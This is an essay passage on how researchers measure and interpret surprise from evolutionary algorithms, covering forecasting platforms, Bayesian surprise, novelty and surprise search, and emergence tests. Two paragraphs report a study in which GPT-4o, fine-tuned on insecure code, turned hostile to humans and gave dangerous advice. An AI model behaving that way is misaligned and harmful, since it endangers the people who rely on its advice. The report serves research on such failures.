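Researchers may also remember being more surprised than they were. The contributors were answering a call for surprising stories, and many had already told theirs as comic relief in talks. People who retell a story for laughs may well exaggerate their surprise. Lehman and colleagues call oral tradition "prone to error", which is one of their reasons for writing the stories down. The collections don't show how far this exaggeration offsets the forgetting.

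The most convincing anecdotes include something the researchers said or did before the explanation was known, because this doesn't depend on anyone remembering a feeling correctly. Carole Knibbe told Laurent Duret that her project had found nothing interesting, which is good evidence of what she thought at the time. Moriarty and Miikkulainen looked for a reason why their robot arm was learning so slowly.

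### Surveys and physiological measures

Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying practitioners to find out how often they experience surprise. A survey would still rely on self-reports, as they point out, but it could supply the missing denominator for a rate of surprise if it also reached people with no surprises to report. Asking researchers about their last ten experiments would work better than asking about their most memorable one.

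They also suggest measuring physiological signals while experimenters work and correlating these with what the experimenters report, although they expect this to be expensive. The measurements would record a reaction before memory could alter it. They would not show what the person had expected, and a racing pulse might have another cause, such as a program crash.

### Forecasts recorded in advance

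Social scientists have an easier method: writing expectations down before seeing the result. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019), in *Predict science to improve science*, note that scientists often judge a new result by how surprising it is, yet have no systematic way to record what they believed beforehand. With recorded forecasts, a team can answer the complaint that its finding was obvious. The forecasts can also make a null result worth publishing if experts had predicted a large effect.

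The three economists set up the Social Science Prediction Platform for this purpose. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms*, a research team posts a 5-to-15-minute survey in which forecasters, mostly other researchers, predict the results. The team can look at the forecasts before running the study or wait and compare them with the data.

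An earlier study by DellaVigna and Pope shows why it helps to ask more than one person. They asked 208 academic experts to forecast the results of 15 ways of motivating people to work on a task. The average forecast was quite accurate and did better than 96% of the individual forecasts. Citations, academic rank and field made no difference to accuracy. So when a result surprises one experienced researcher, the average expectation in the field may have been much closer to it. Most anecdotes about evolutionary search record the expectations of one person or a small team.

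#### Can experts predict machine-learning results?

Some recent studies have tested experts on results in machine learning, the field that Dharna and colleagues cover. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in language processing to read descriptions of two competing methods and predict which had performed better on a set of benchmarks. They recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics, and used 45 pairs of methods from published papers. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each prediction.

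Wen and colleagues chose challenging pairs, and the majority vote of five experts picked the winner in 48.9% of them, no better than the 50% expected from guessing. Taking only the best expert on each topic raised this to 60.0%, but those experts were chosen by their scores on the same pairs, so that figure overstates their accuracy. A language model trained on the outcomes of earlier comparisons got 64.4%. With only 45 pairs, these percentages correspond to 22, 27 and 29 correct answers, and chance alone could account for much of the difference.

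*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reported a more favourable result for people. Participants answered questions about 100 AI-related advances, with a packet of evidence for each, and were right on 73.0% of the yes-or-no questions and 67.0% of the multiple-choice ones. Many of the advances had already happened by the time of the test. Participants were told to skip any they recognised, but a half-remembered headline could still have helped them.

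The two results are compatible because judging an advance's feasibility from a packet of evidence is a different task from choosing between two methods that both looked good enough to publish. Neither study was specifically about evolutionary algorithms, so they give only a rough idea of how well specialists might predict an evolutionary run.

To measure surprise, a study also has to ask how confident people are in their predictions, because a wrong prediction isn't always a surprise. An expert who thinks two methods are equally likely to win will be wrong half the time when asked to pick one, but should never be surprised by the result.

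#### Applying this to evolutionary search

Suppose researchers plan 200 evolutionary runs and, before each one, write down a range that they are 95% sure will contain the final score. If their confidence is justified, about 10 scores will fall outside their ranges. If 40 do, the researchers were surprised four times as often as they should have been. This method would give a real rate of surprise because it also counts the uneventful runs.

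Predicting results before a run works less well for strange behaviour. A team can predict a robot's speed, but it can't assign a probability to a gait that nobody has imagined. One solution is to have outsiders rate how surprising the results are after the run and before publication, as the AI researcher Owain Evans and his colleagues did in 2025. They had trained GPT-4o to write insecure computer code and found that it also became hostile to humans and gave dangerous advice in unrelated conversations. According to Evans's description, quoted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025), the team hid its actual results in a long list of plausible experiments and outcomes and asked researchers to rate how surprising each would be. The raters found the actual results highly surprising.

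When the paper came out, some readers said they had expected its results. *On Emergent Misalignment* reproduces one such exchange, in which Evans pointed to the survey. He later described it to 80,000 Hours as "a little survey", so it is only a weak measure of surprise. Its design is sound, however, because the raters did not know which results were real, so hindsight could not have biased their ratings.

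Cully's team could have done the same with the six-legged robot by showing other roboticists some cells from the grid and asking which ones the algorithm would fill. The survey would probably understate the surprise a little, because reading "no foot touches the ground" on a list prompts people to wonder how a robot might do it, and they may think of the elbows.

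## Surprise, novelty and creativity

A surprising result contradicts what someone expected. A novel result differs from everything produced before it, whether or not anyone expected it. A creative result is usually defined as one that is both original and effective. The three often occur together, but surprise and novelty can each occur without the other, and a result can be both surprising and novel without being creative.

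### Novelty needs a memory, surprise needs a prediction

Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, distinguish novelty from surprise by the process behind each. An observer recognises something as novel by comparing it with a memory of earlier things, but is surprised only if a new observation contradicts an expectation. Expectations come from past experience, but a person can notice that one has failed without searching through that experience.

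*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2017) illustrates the difference between novelty and surprise with a card game in which the player guesses the next card. If every card so far has been different, the player learns to expect another new one. Another new card is then maximally novel but hardly surprising. If an earlier card comes up again instead, it has little novelty but surprises the player.

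Evolutionary algorithms produce novelty easily. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ strings of 64 bits, so a random one has almost certainly never existed before, yet it surprises nobody. Anyone claiming novelty therefore has to specify what they are comparing (the genome, the behaviour or the general method) and with what (the same run, the published literature or nature). Barto and colleagues also cite a distinction by the psychologist Daniel Berlyne. An absolutely novel stimulus has a feature that the observer has never experienced, while a relatively novel one combines familiar features in an unfamiliar way. The elbow-walking robot was relatively novel, since the team had built the elbows themselves.

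Four cases from the experiments described so far show the possible combinations.

| Result | Novel? | Surprising to the researchers? |
|---|---|---|
| Cully's robot walks on its elbows (2015) | Yes | Yes |
| Batra's robot also walks without foot contact (2024) | No, the 2015 result was similar | Yes |
| MAP-Elites finds a slightly faster version of an ordinary gait | Yes, in a small way | No |
| The bit-counting search reaches 111111 | No | No |

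### The standard definition of creativity

Lehman and colleagues use what psychologists call the standard definition of creativity, which requires something to be both original and effective. They acknowledge that the word has many other meanings but want to avoid a philosophical quagmire. The definition doesn't require foresight, intention or surprise, so an evolutionary process can meet it. Natural evolution has found several different structures for flight and several ways of getting energy from inorganic sources. Lehman and colleagues argue that everyone would call a human engineer creative for inventing these, and that it would be parochial to withhold the word from evolution.

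The definition doesn't specify what a result has to be effective for. Sims's falling towers raised the score but were useless as walkers. They count as creative if the standard is the fitness function, but not if it is Sims's purpose. Sims's purpose seems the better standard for engineering, because otherwise every new exploit of a faulty evaluator would count as creative.

Originality and effectiveness also come in degrees, so a creativity score has to combine them. Adding them would give an aeroplane made of cinder blocks a high score for originality alone. Multiplying them avoids this, because a zero for either makes the product zero. Kim and Runco, in *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity*, propose a weighted geometric mean, which has the same property and lets the weights vary with the context.

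### Boden's three kinds of surprise

In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable. She distinguishes two senses of "new". An idea is P-creative (for "psychological") if it is new to the person who has it, even if others had it long before. For example, a schoolgirl who compares sleep to knitting up a ravelled sleeve has a P-creative idea if she has never read *Macbeth*. An idea is H-creative (for "historical") if, as far as anyone knows, nobody has had it before.

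Boden then distinguishes three kinds of surprise and matches each with a way of being creative.

- An idea can be surprising because it is unfamiliar or improbable, like an outsider winning the Derby at 100 to 1. This corresponds to combinational creativity, which joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way.
- An idea can fit a familiar style of thinking although nobody had noticed that the style allowed it. This corresponds to exploratory creativity. Boden compares it to turning off the motorway onto a small road that was on the map all along.
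- An idea can seem impossible. This corresponds to transformational creativity, in which someone changes the rules of the style so that previously unthinkable ideas become possible.

Boden puts some evolutionary programs in the last group, including systems that make random changes to their own image-generating rules while a person picks the most attractive pictures to breed from. She writes that the pictures often cause the deepest kind of surprise because viewers can't see how a daughter image is related to its parent.

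The elbow-walking robot is harder to classify. Cully's team experienced the third kind of surprise, since they had thought the gait impossible. But the search did not transform the space it explored, because the body, the encoding and the grid were fixed before the run and already allowed the gait. Boden's conceptual spaces are styles of thought in people's minds, so one can say that the algorithm explored its own space and the result changed the team's. That seems right, but it means that the kind of surprise need not match the kind of creativity, since it was the team that was surprised and the algorithm that searched. A researcher's astonishment is therefore poor evidence of how radical the search was.

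### Should surprise be part of the definition?

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, argues that creativity needs surprise as a third criterion beside novelty and utility, much as a patentable invention has to be non-obvious as well as new and useful. He multiplies the three:

C = N × U × S

Each factor runs from 0 to 1. Novelty N is roughly 1 − p, where p is the probability of generating the idea. Utility U is roughly the probability that the idea survives testing. Surprise S is roughly 1 − v, where v is how confident one was before testing that the idea would prove useful. Suppose an idea has N = 0.9 and U = 0.9. If nobody expected much of it (v = 0.2), its creativity is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.65. If an expert was nearly sure it would work (v = 0.9), its creativity drops to about 0.08.

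Simonton includes a third criterion because new and useful ideas can be routine. For example, two theories that led to equivalent equations explained why the Michelson–Morley experiment failed to detect the ether. The Lorentz–FitzGerald contraction modified classical physics to fit the result, while Einstein's special relativity started from principles that challenged classical physics. Simonton argues that the two would count as equally creative if judged only on novelty and utility, and that the third criterion gives Einstein more credit. He adds that a low v makes trial and error unavoidable, because nobody can identify the useful ideas without testing them.

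One of Simonton's own cases suggests an objection. In the 1870s two inventors in California, Hesse and Pelton, independently built the same water wheel for gold mining. Hesse saw it as a more or less obvious extension of an earlier device and did not bother to patent it. Pelton had a different starting point and was surprised by the idea, which came to him when he happened to see water splashing. Simonton concludes that Pelton's wheel was subjectively more creative. So two identical wheels differ in creativity only because of what their inventors already knew, and a less knowledgeable inventor scores higher.

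Simonton accepts that creativity has subjective and objective versions and would let qualified judges settle the objective one. That works fairly well for human inventors but less well for evolutionary search, where it is unclear whose expectation should supply v. Random mutation involves no expectation of usefulness, so from the algorithm's side v is 0 for every mutant and the third factor never distinguishes one from another. If v comes from the researcher instead, the creativity of an evolved robot would depend on how well its builder understood the simulator. The standard definition avoids this problem, and researchers can still report surprise separately. They can then also report surprising results that are not inventions, such as the genetic algorithm's defeat on the Royal Road.

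### Two measures of surprise

Psychologists and neuroscientists have tried to measure surprise. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 mathematical definitions and reports no consensus on which is right. Among the best-known definitions, one measures how improbable an outcome was, and another measures how much it changed someone's beliefs.

Surprisal measures improbability. If a person gave an outcome the probability p, its surprisal in bits is

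surprisal = −log₂ p

Surprisal rises by one bit each time the probability halves. Suppose one researcher gives a robot a 1% chance of learning to walk backwards, and a colleague gives it a 50% chance. If the robot does learn to, the first researcher's surprisal is log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits and the colleague's is 1 bit.

Bayesian surprise measures the change in belief. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, start with a person's probabilities for a set of hypotheses about the world. When data arrive, Bayes' theorem turns these prior probabilities into posterior ones. Bayesian surprise is the divergence of the posterior from the prior:

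Bayesian surprise = Σ P(M|D) × log₂ [P(M|D) / P(M)]

Here M stands for each hypothesis in turn, D for the data, P(M) for the prior and P(M|D) for the posterior. If the data leave every probability unchanged, each logarithm is zero and so is the surprise. If, for example, Moriarty and Miikkulainen had put the chance of a new bug in their robot-arm simulator at 10% and raised it to 90% when training took five times as long, their Bayesian surprise would have been 0.9 × log₂ 9 + 0.1 × log₂ (1/9) ≈ 2.5 bits.

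#### A hundred coin tosses

An outcome can have high surprisal but no Bayesian surprise. When an observer who is certain that a coin is fair tosses it 100 times, any particular sequence, including 100 heads in a row, has probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and so carries 100 bits of surprisal. But no sequence changes the observer's certainty that the coin is fair, so the Bayesian surprise is zero.

In real life nobody is that certain about a coin. Suppose the observer thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the coin has two heads, and otherwise believes it is fair. After 100 heads, the observer is practically sure that it has two heads. This change from one in a million to near certainty is a Bayesian surprise of log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20 bits. An ordinary mixed sequence only rules out the two-headed coin, which the observer already thought very unlikely, so the Bayesian surprise is about a millionth of a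 bit.

Surprisal ranks the two sequences the other way round. The mixed sequence has about 100 bits, whereas 100 heads has only about 20, because the small chance of a two-headed coin makes 100 heads far more probable than any other sequence. Most people would be astonished by 100 heads and bored by the mixed sequence, so Bayesian surprise is closer to their reaction here.

Television static is a similar case. Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues (2016), in *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing*, explain that the first frame of static is surprising on both measures, because it is unpredictable and suggests that the set has broken. Later frames are just as unpredictable pixel by pixel, so their surprisal stays high, but they no longer change what the viewer believes. Much of what an evolutionary algorithm produces is like the later frames, because each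 mutant has an improbable genome but the researcher learns nothing from nearly all of them.

Surprisal works better as a measure of surprise if one calculates it for a description of the outcome instead of the exact outcome. Barto and colleagues report an example from Günther Palm, in which a lottery draws 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. That draw is as probable as any other set of six numbers, but Palm says it is surprising because very few draws have such a simple description. Similarly, a researcher could assign a probability to "walks without using its feet" instead of to one exact series of joint angles. But the surprisal then depends on the description, and someone who chooses the description after seeing the result can make almost anything look improbable.

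#### Which measure fits what researchers report

Lehman and colleagues' definition of surprise, a significant departure from expectations, sounds more like surprisal than like Bayesian surprise. But the cases researchers retell are mostly those that changed their minds. Cully's team stopped believing that walking requires feet, and Forrest and Mitchell's result changed what people thought a genetic algorithm was good for. Bayesian surprise fits these cases better, and it also explains why nobody mentions the millions of mutants that are improbable but change nobody's mind.

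Bayesian surprise fits the moment of surprise less well. *Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016) points out that it can only be calculated after learning, while neural data suggest that the brain responds to surprise within 400 milliseconds. Researchers often react to a strange result long before they know what to conclude from it. Moriarty and Miikkulainen, for example, noticed the robot arm's slow training before they knew its cause. Change-point detection surprise, another group in Modirshanechi and colleagues' taxonomy, suits this case especially well because it measures the probability that the environment has changed.

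Bayesian surprise can also be too small for an experienced observer. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) notes that each new observation moves beliefs less as data accumulate, so the measure may miss rare but meaningful anomalies. Suppose a researcher initially treats every possible rate of odd runs as equally likely, then sees 1,000 ordinary runs. The probability that the next run is odd is now 1 in 1,002. If it is odd, the surprisal is about 10 bits, but the Bayesian surprise is only about 0.6 bits, because the estimated rate rises just from about 0.1% to 0.2%. That small number is right if the researcher only wants to know how often odd runs occur, but it badly understates the result's importance if the odd run exposes a bug that also affected the other 1,000. In that case, the researcher should have included a hypothesis about bugs.

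*Human Perception of Surprise* (2018) acknowledges that there is little direct evidence on how well either measure matches people's own reports of surprise. Itti and Baldi tested theirs by tracking the eye movements of eight people watching video clips. They found that 72% of gaze shifts went to places on the screen with above-average Bayesian surprise, rising to 84% for places that all four viewers of a clip looked at. This is good evidence about attention, but the calculation used simple features such as colour and motion and left out the viewers' beliefs about the scene. A researcher's surprise at an evolved robot depends mostly on such beliefs.

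Both measures fail when nobody considered the outcome. If Cully's team had given zero probability to a robot walking with no foot contact, the surprisal would have been infinite, and no amount of video would have convinced them, because Bayes' theorem can't raise a hypothesis from a prior of zero. They were convinced at once, which suggests that they had never assigned a probability to that kind of gait, and neither formula covers adding a new possibility to the list. A forecaster can reserve, say, 1% for "something else", but then every unlisted outcome has a surprisal of 6.6 bits, whether the robot walks on its elbows or the program crashes, so surprisal can't distinguish interesting surprises from dull ones.

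### Old inventions in a new medium

Convergence with biology provides the clearest cases of surprise without much novelty, because nature has had the invention for a very long time.

#### Parasites in Tierra

The 80-instruction ancestor in Tierra included a routine for copying itself. Programs could not overwrite each other's memory, but they could read it and run the code in it. A program called its copying routine by searching nearby memory for a particular pattern of instructions, and it found its own beginning and end in a similar way.

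This arrangement made parasites possible. A mutation could turn a marker in the middle of a program into a copy of the end marker, so that the program measured its own length as 45 instructions instead of 80. Its offspring then lacked the copying routine. When one of them searched for the routine, it found and used the one in a neighbouring program. These parasites reproduced faster than their hosts because they had only 45 instructions to copy, but they could not reproduce alone. If they became too common, they ran short of hosts and declined. Some hosts evolved resistance, and later programs captured a parasite's computing time and used it to copy themselves.

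Parasites were new in Tierra, though they already existed in nature. Ray, an ecologist, knew about them and was surprised by how soon they appeared. The short programs closely resembled biological parasites, since they depended on their hosts to reproduce and left those hosts with less computing time. Parasitism was possible because Ray let programs run each other's code, so the result shows that it arises easily under that rule, but not that it will arise in every system of self-copying programs.

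#### The EQU experiment in Avida

Lenski published an Avida experiment on complex features in 2003 with Charles Ofria and others. It centred on the equality function, EQU, which tests whether the bits match at each position in two 32-bit numbers. The organisms had only one logical instruction, NAND, which outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. Computing EQU takes at least five NAND operations, plus other instructions to fetch the numbers and move intermediate results.

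The team started 50 populations, each with room for 3,600 organisms, from an ancestor that could copy itself but perform no logic. They rewarded nine logical functions with extra computing time. The reward doubled with each level of difficulty, so EQU, the hardest function, earned the most. EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations. The first organism in a lineage to perform it differed from its parent by only one or two mutations, but the function also depended on many earlier mutations.

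A control experiment showed that the simpler functions served as stepping stones to EQU. When the team rewarded only EQU, none of 50 populations evolved it. No single simpler function was essential, however, since EQU still evolved in some populations when the team withheld the reward for any one of them.

The team also tested whether EQU depended on an earlier harmful mutation. In one lineage, the last mutation before EQU appeared had cut fitness by about half. When they reversed it in the organism that could perform EQU, the organism lost the function.

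Equality is a textbook operation, and Lenski's team had put it on the list of rewards themselves, so the function was hardly novel. Biologists had also discussed since the 1930s how a population might pass through less fit forms on its way to fitter ones. The evolved programs were new, but the role of the harmful mutations surprised the team most. They could trace these mutations because Avida records every ancestor, which biologists can almost never do for a natural organism.

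### Novelty search

Lenski's team knew which simpler functions to reward because they understood the logic. In most engineering problems nobody knows the intermediate steps, and some of them may look nothing like the goal. The computer scientist Kenneth Stanley concluded from a picture of a car that this was a serious problem for evolutionary algorithms in general.

Picbreeder, a website launched in 2007 by Stanley's group at the University of Central Florida, let visitors breed pictures. The site displayed a set of images, the visitor picked the ones they liked, and the program showed mutated offspring of those. Visitors could publish their results for others to breed further. Stanley once started from an image that looked like an alien's face. After some rounds of breeding, the eyes had moved down and become the wheels of a car. He had not been trying to get a car, and if he had selected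 for resemblance to one, he would have had no reason to keep the face. Biologists call a similar change of function exaptation. Lehman and colleagues give the example of feathers, which may have kept dinosaurs warm before birds used them for flight.

One car is weak evidence for a general theory, because people don't report the alien faces that led nowhere. But it gave Stanley and Joel Lehman an idea they could test. In 2008 they introduced novelty search, an evolutionary algorithm that ignores the goal when choosing parents and favors candidates that behave differently from earlier ones.

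The standard test is a robot in a maze, controlled by an evolved neural network. An ordinary fitness function rewards the robot for finishing a short straight-line distance from the goal. This reward is deceptive if a dead end lies just across a wall from the goal, because robots collect there and any route out takes them further away. Novelty search records where each robot finishes and scores it by its average distance from the nearest end points of other robots, commonly the closest 15. These other robots come from the current population and an archive of robots that were novel in earlier generations. Once many robots have finished in the dead end, a robot that finishes there gets a score near zero, so selection favours robots that finish elsewhere.

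The search stops when a robot happens to reach the goal. The experimenter still has a great deal of influence, because they have to decide which differences in behaviour count. In the maze, only the final position counts, so a robot that takes a completely new route to a spot that earlier robots have reached gets no credit.

### Surprise search

Gravina and colleagues asked whether an algorithm would do better if it rewarded surprise instead of novelty. Their algorithm, surprise search, predicts where in the maze the next population of robots will end up and rewards robots that end up elsewhere.

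1. In each generation, the algorithm sorts the robots' final positions into groups of nearby points and finds the centre of each group.
2. It matches each centre with the corresponding one from the generation before.
3. It assumes that each centre will move the same distance again in the same direction, which gives a predicted point for the next generation.
4. It scores each new robot by its distance from the nearest predicted point, or by the average distance from the nearest two.

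Suppose a single group's centre moves from (40, 60) to (50, 60) from one generation to the next. The predicted point is then (60, 60). A robot that ends at (61, 60) scores 1, even if no robot has been there before, while one that ends back at (40, 60) scores 20. Novelty search would probably score the first robot higher, since earlier robots have already ended around (40, 60).

Gravina and colleagues ran each method 100 times on four mazes. The table gives the number of successful runs on the three harder mazes. It includes a version of surprise search that skips the prediction and measures distance from the current groups instead.

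| Maze | Surprise search | Novelty search | Surprise search without prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 99 | 93 | 61 |
| Very hard | 99 | 85 | 88 |
| Extremely hard | 67 | 48 | 39 |

Ordinary search, which rewards closeness to the goal, never solved the very hard or extremely hard maze. Surprise search was faster than novelty search on both, averaging 76,261 evaluations against 115,600 on the very hard maze and 154,794 against 178,045 on the extremely hard one. The gap of six runs on the hard maze could be luck, but the gaps on the other two are too large for that.

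The comparison on these mazes is somewhat biased towards surprise search, because Gravina and colleagues tuned both methods to each maze but tried far more combinations of settings for surprise search than for novelty search. Their second experiment is fairer, because they fixed the settings and ran each method 50 times on each of 60 randomly generated mazes. Surprise search had more successes than novelty search in 40% of the mazes and fewer in 8%, and the two tied in the rest. Its successful runs took 71,865 evaluations on average, about 6% fewer than the 76,225 for novelty search. Surprise search therefore seems to have a real but modest advantage on mazes that were not designed to be deceptive.

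It is less clear why surprise search works. It performed very poorly when the predicted points were random, so the predictions need to bear some relation to where the robots are going. Gravina and colleagues suggest that surprise search benefits from returning to places it has already visited, which novelty search discourages. The robots that return have different and often larger neural networks, and may get further from there the second time. On the extremely hard maze, successful networks averaged 158 connections with surprise search and 42 with novelty search. Gravina and colleagues say they still lack empirical evidence for this explanation.

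The prediction in surprise search covers one generation and is made by extending a line through two points. A researcher's expectations are broader and include beliefs about what robots can do, how the simulator works and whether the run will succeed. A robot that returns to a familiar corner can therefore get a high surprise score even though the person watching finds it ordinary. Conversely, suppose a group of robots moved steadily, a little further each generation, through a gap in the wall that the designer had not noticed. The designer would be surprised when they came out on the other side, but the algorithm would give them low scores because it had predicted each step well.

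## Whether a program can surprise the person who wrote it

Some people doubt that the author of a program can be surprised by it at all, except through carelessness. Their argument is short.

1. A program does only what its instructions tell it to do.
2. The author knows the instructions, having written them.
3. So the author knows what the program will do, and nothing it does can be a surprise.

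The anecdotes alone don't refute this, because a defender can reply that the surprised researchers should have read their own code more carefully.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

People usually trace the argument to Ada Lovelace, who published notes in the 1840s on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the machine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do whatever we know how to order it to perform.

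That claim is about where ideas come from, and it leaves plenty of room for surprise. Lovelace also wrote that the engine could solve a formula that nobody had worked out before. She mentioned the motion of the moon, where earlier calculations agreed exactly on only 101 of about 295 coefficients. Anyone who used the engine to settle the rest would have learned something new.

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) discusses the objection that a machine can never "take us by surprise." The mathematician Alan Turing replied, "Machines take me by surprise with great frequency." Often this was because he had not done enough calculation to know what to expect. At other times he had calculated in a hurry, for example by assuming that the voltage was the same at two points, and had forgotten the assumption by the time the experiment was over. He thought the objection rested on the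 false assumption that a mind knows all the consequences of a fact as soon as it knows the fact.

The argument therefore fails at step 3, because someone can know the rules without knowing what follows from them. In a small example from the same paper, the task is to find a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The question determines the answer, yet most people have to work through the squares in that range (64, 81, 100, 121, 144, 169 and 196) to find that only 81 fits, since 8 + 1 = 9 and 9² = 81. An evolutionary run can involve millions of steps, each of which depends on the ones before.

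Steps 1 and 2 can fail too. The OSCAR-6 simulator followed its code, but Moriarty and Miikkulainen were wrong about what that code specified. Thompson's circuit relied on physical effects that were not part of any instructions. But the failure of step 3 matters more, because better programming would not fix it.

Turing expected his critic to answer that when a machine surprises someone, the surprise comes from that person's own creative mental act, and the machine deserves no credit. He replied that finding something surprising takes as much of a creative act whether the source is a person, a book or a machine. His reply is enough to defend the claim that machines surprise people, but it doesn't settle who deserves the credit.

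Later in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Turing proposed building a simple "child machine" and teaching it, which he compared to evolution. The machine's structure would be the hereditary material, changes to it would be mutations, and the experimenter's judgment would replace natural selection. He expected the teacher to be largely ignorant of what went on inside the machine, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. Someone who writes an evolutionary algorithm is in a similar position. They write the rules for copying, varying and scoring candidates, but not the candidates themselves, so they may know every line of the program and still never have seen anything like the winning genome.

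### What computability theory proves

Lehman and colleagues look for firmer support in theoretical computer science. They write that for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running them, and they cite Turing's 1936 paper. That paper is the usual source for the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will stop on a given input or run forever.

No program can solve the halting problem for every program and input. Suppose someone had written a checker that could. They could then write a second program, Contrary, that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. Contrary then does the opposite, looping for ever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs for ever". When Contrary is given its own text, the checker's answer is therefore wrong either way, so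 the checker cannot exist.

Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to almost every question about what programs compute. If some programs have a given property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no general method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property. One such property is giving the output 0 for at least one input.

Neither theorem settles whether evolutionary algorithms can surprise their authors. Both rule out a single method that works for all programs, but some programs, such as one that prints "hello" and stops, are still easy to predict.

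Evolutionary runs are also finite. A run with 128 genomes and 200 generations involves at most 25,600 evaluations, and if each has a time limit, the run is certain to stop. Its "random" choices normally come from a formula that starts from a number called the seed. Anyone with the same software, hardware and seed can usually repeat the run exactly. The halting problem therefore does not prevent a researcher from predicting the result by running it on another computer first.

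Running a program doesn't solve the halting problem, since a program that has run for a year might still stop tomorrow. The theorem therefore doesn't address whether people can learn an outcome without running the program, and Lehman and colleagues need a result that does. The time hierarchy theorem comes closer, because it implies that no general method can predict the first million steps of every program in far fewer than a million steps. But it doesn't rule out a shortcut for a particular program.

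### Systems without a shortcut

Two ideas from the study of complex systems help explain how a program can surprise the person who wrote it. The philosopher Mark Bedau proposed the concept of weak emergence in 1997. A large-scale feature of a system is weakly emergent if it follows from the small-scale rules and starting conditions but can be derived from them only by simulation. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its later states without going through the intermediate ones. In *Emergence in artificial life*, Gershenson (2021) sums this up as "no shortcuts to the future" and writes that weak emergence requires nothing more.

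A standard example is the Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies according to the state of its neighbours. The rules fit in a few lines and contain nothing about movement, yet some patterns travel across the grid.

Both ideas apply to finite runs and to individual systems, so they avoid the main problems with the halting argument. They also explain how a careful author who knows every instruction can still be surprised, because if there is no shortcut, the author can only find out the result by running the experiment.

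It is hard to show that an actual evolutionary run has no shortcut, meaning a way to predict its result without running it. Failing to find a shortcut does not prove that there isn't one, and a run may have a shortcut to its general result but not to its details. For example, nobody could list the exact strings that random-mutation hill climbing visits on the Royal Road function without running it, but a short formula gave a good estimate of the average number of evaluations it needed. Researchers often care more about such averages than about the details.

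### Unpredictable results that surprise nobody

A program can be unpredictable without being surprising. Turing described a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. Users who know this expect an unpredictable number, so getting one doesn't surprise them. They would be surprised if the program gave the same reply to ten different numbers. The same is true of random-number generators, which people use because they can't predict the output.

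This also limits what a mathematical measure of emergence can reveal about surprise. Gershenson uses

E = −(1 / log₂ n) × Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where n is the number of possible symbols and pᵢ is the probability of each. It equals the average surprisal, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A fair coin scores 1, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time scores about 0.47, and a two-headed coin scores 0. Gershenson means E to measure new information, and it works well for that. As a measure of astonishment it would fail, because it gives its highest score to ordinary coin tosses.

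A result can be surprising even if it was predictable. Suppose a simulated tower 20 metres tall topples over without its base slipping. Its centre moves 10 metres sideways, which averages 1 metre per second over a ten-second test. Anyone could have worked out before running the simulation that a score based on average speed might reward tall bodies that fall over. The calculation would have taken Sims about a minute, but his towers were surprising because he had no reason to do it.

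A program's author can be surprised whenever they haven't checked an expectation about what it will do. Irreducibility can make checking take as much computation as running the experiment.

### The emergence test

Unchecked expectations explain initial surprise, but some results still puzzle people who know exactly how the system works. In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999), Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère proposed a test for such cases. They complained that researchers in artificial life, the field that builds lifelike systems, too readily called any striking behaviour "emergent" and then stopped looking for its cause. Their test involves a designer and an observer, who can be the same person, and has three clauses.

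1. Design: the designer uses one language, L1, to specify how the parts of the system interact locally.
2. Observation: the observer knows the whole design, but uses another language, L2, to describe what the system does as a whole when it runs.
3. Surprise: L1 and L2 are distinct, and the causal link between the programmed interactions and the observed behaviour is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

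A "language" here is a vocabulary for describing the system, such as "turn left on a black cell" or "builds a road". Under the second clause, the observer has everything the author has in step 2 of the argument, so surprises that come from misreading the code don't count. Ronald and colleagues add that people are easily surprised. Under the third clause, surprise depends on how hard it is to get from L1 to L2 once the observer starts thinking about it.

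They applied the test to four systems.

| System | Design (L1) | Observation (L2) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated wasps | Each wasp places bricks according to the bricks around it | The architecture of a whole nest | Emergent |
| Langton's ant | The ant moves one cell, repaints it and turns | A repeating "highway" | Emergent |
| Simulated birds | Each bird steers by its neighbours | A flock parts round an obstacle and reunites | Emergent in 1987, arguably not by 1999 |
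| Wheeled robot | The robot seeks walls and avoids obstacles | The robot follows a wall | Not emergent |

Langton's ant is the clearest example of a program that can surprise the person who wrote it. The ant moves one cell at a time on a grid, turning right on white cells and left on black ones, and it switches the color of each cell before leaving it. After thousands of moves it begins to build a "highway", a strip of fixed width whose pattern repeats indefinitely. Someone can learn the rules in a minute and still have no idea why they produce a highway.

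Luc Steels, who designed the robot, had called its wall-following emergent because no part of the controller sensed or used a constant distance from the wall. Ronald and colleagues disagreed, because an observer who knows that the robot seeks walls and avoids obstacles can easily deduce that it will follow walls. A behavior does not pass their test just because the observer describes it with a word that was not used in the design.

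#### An evolved robot

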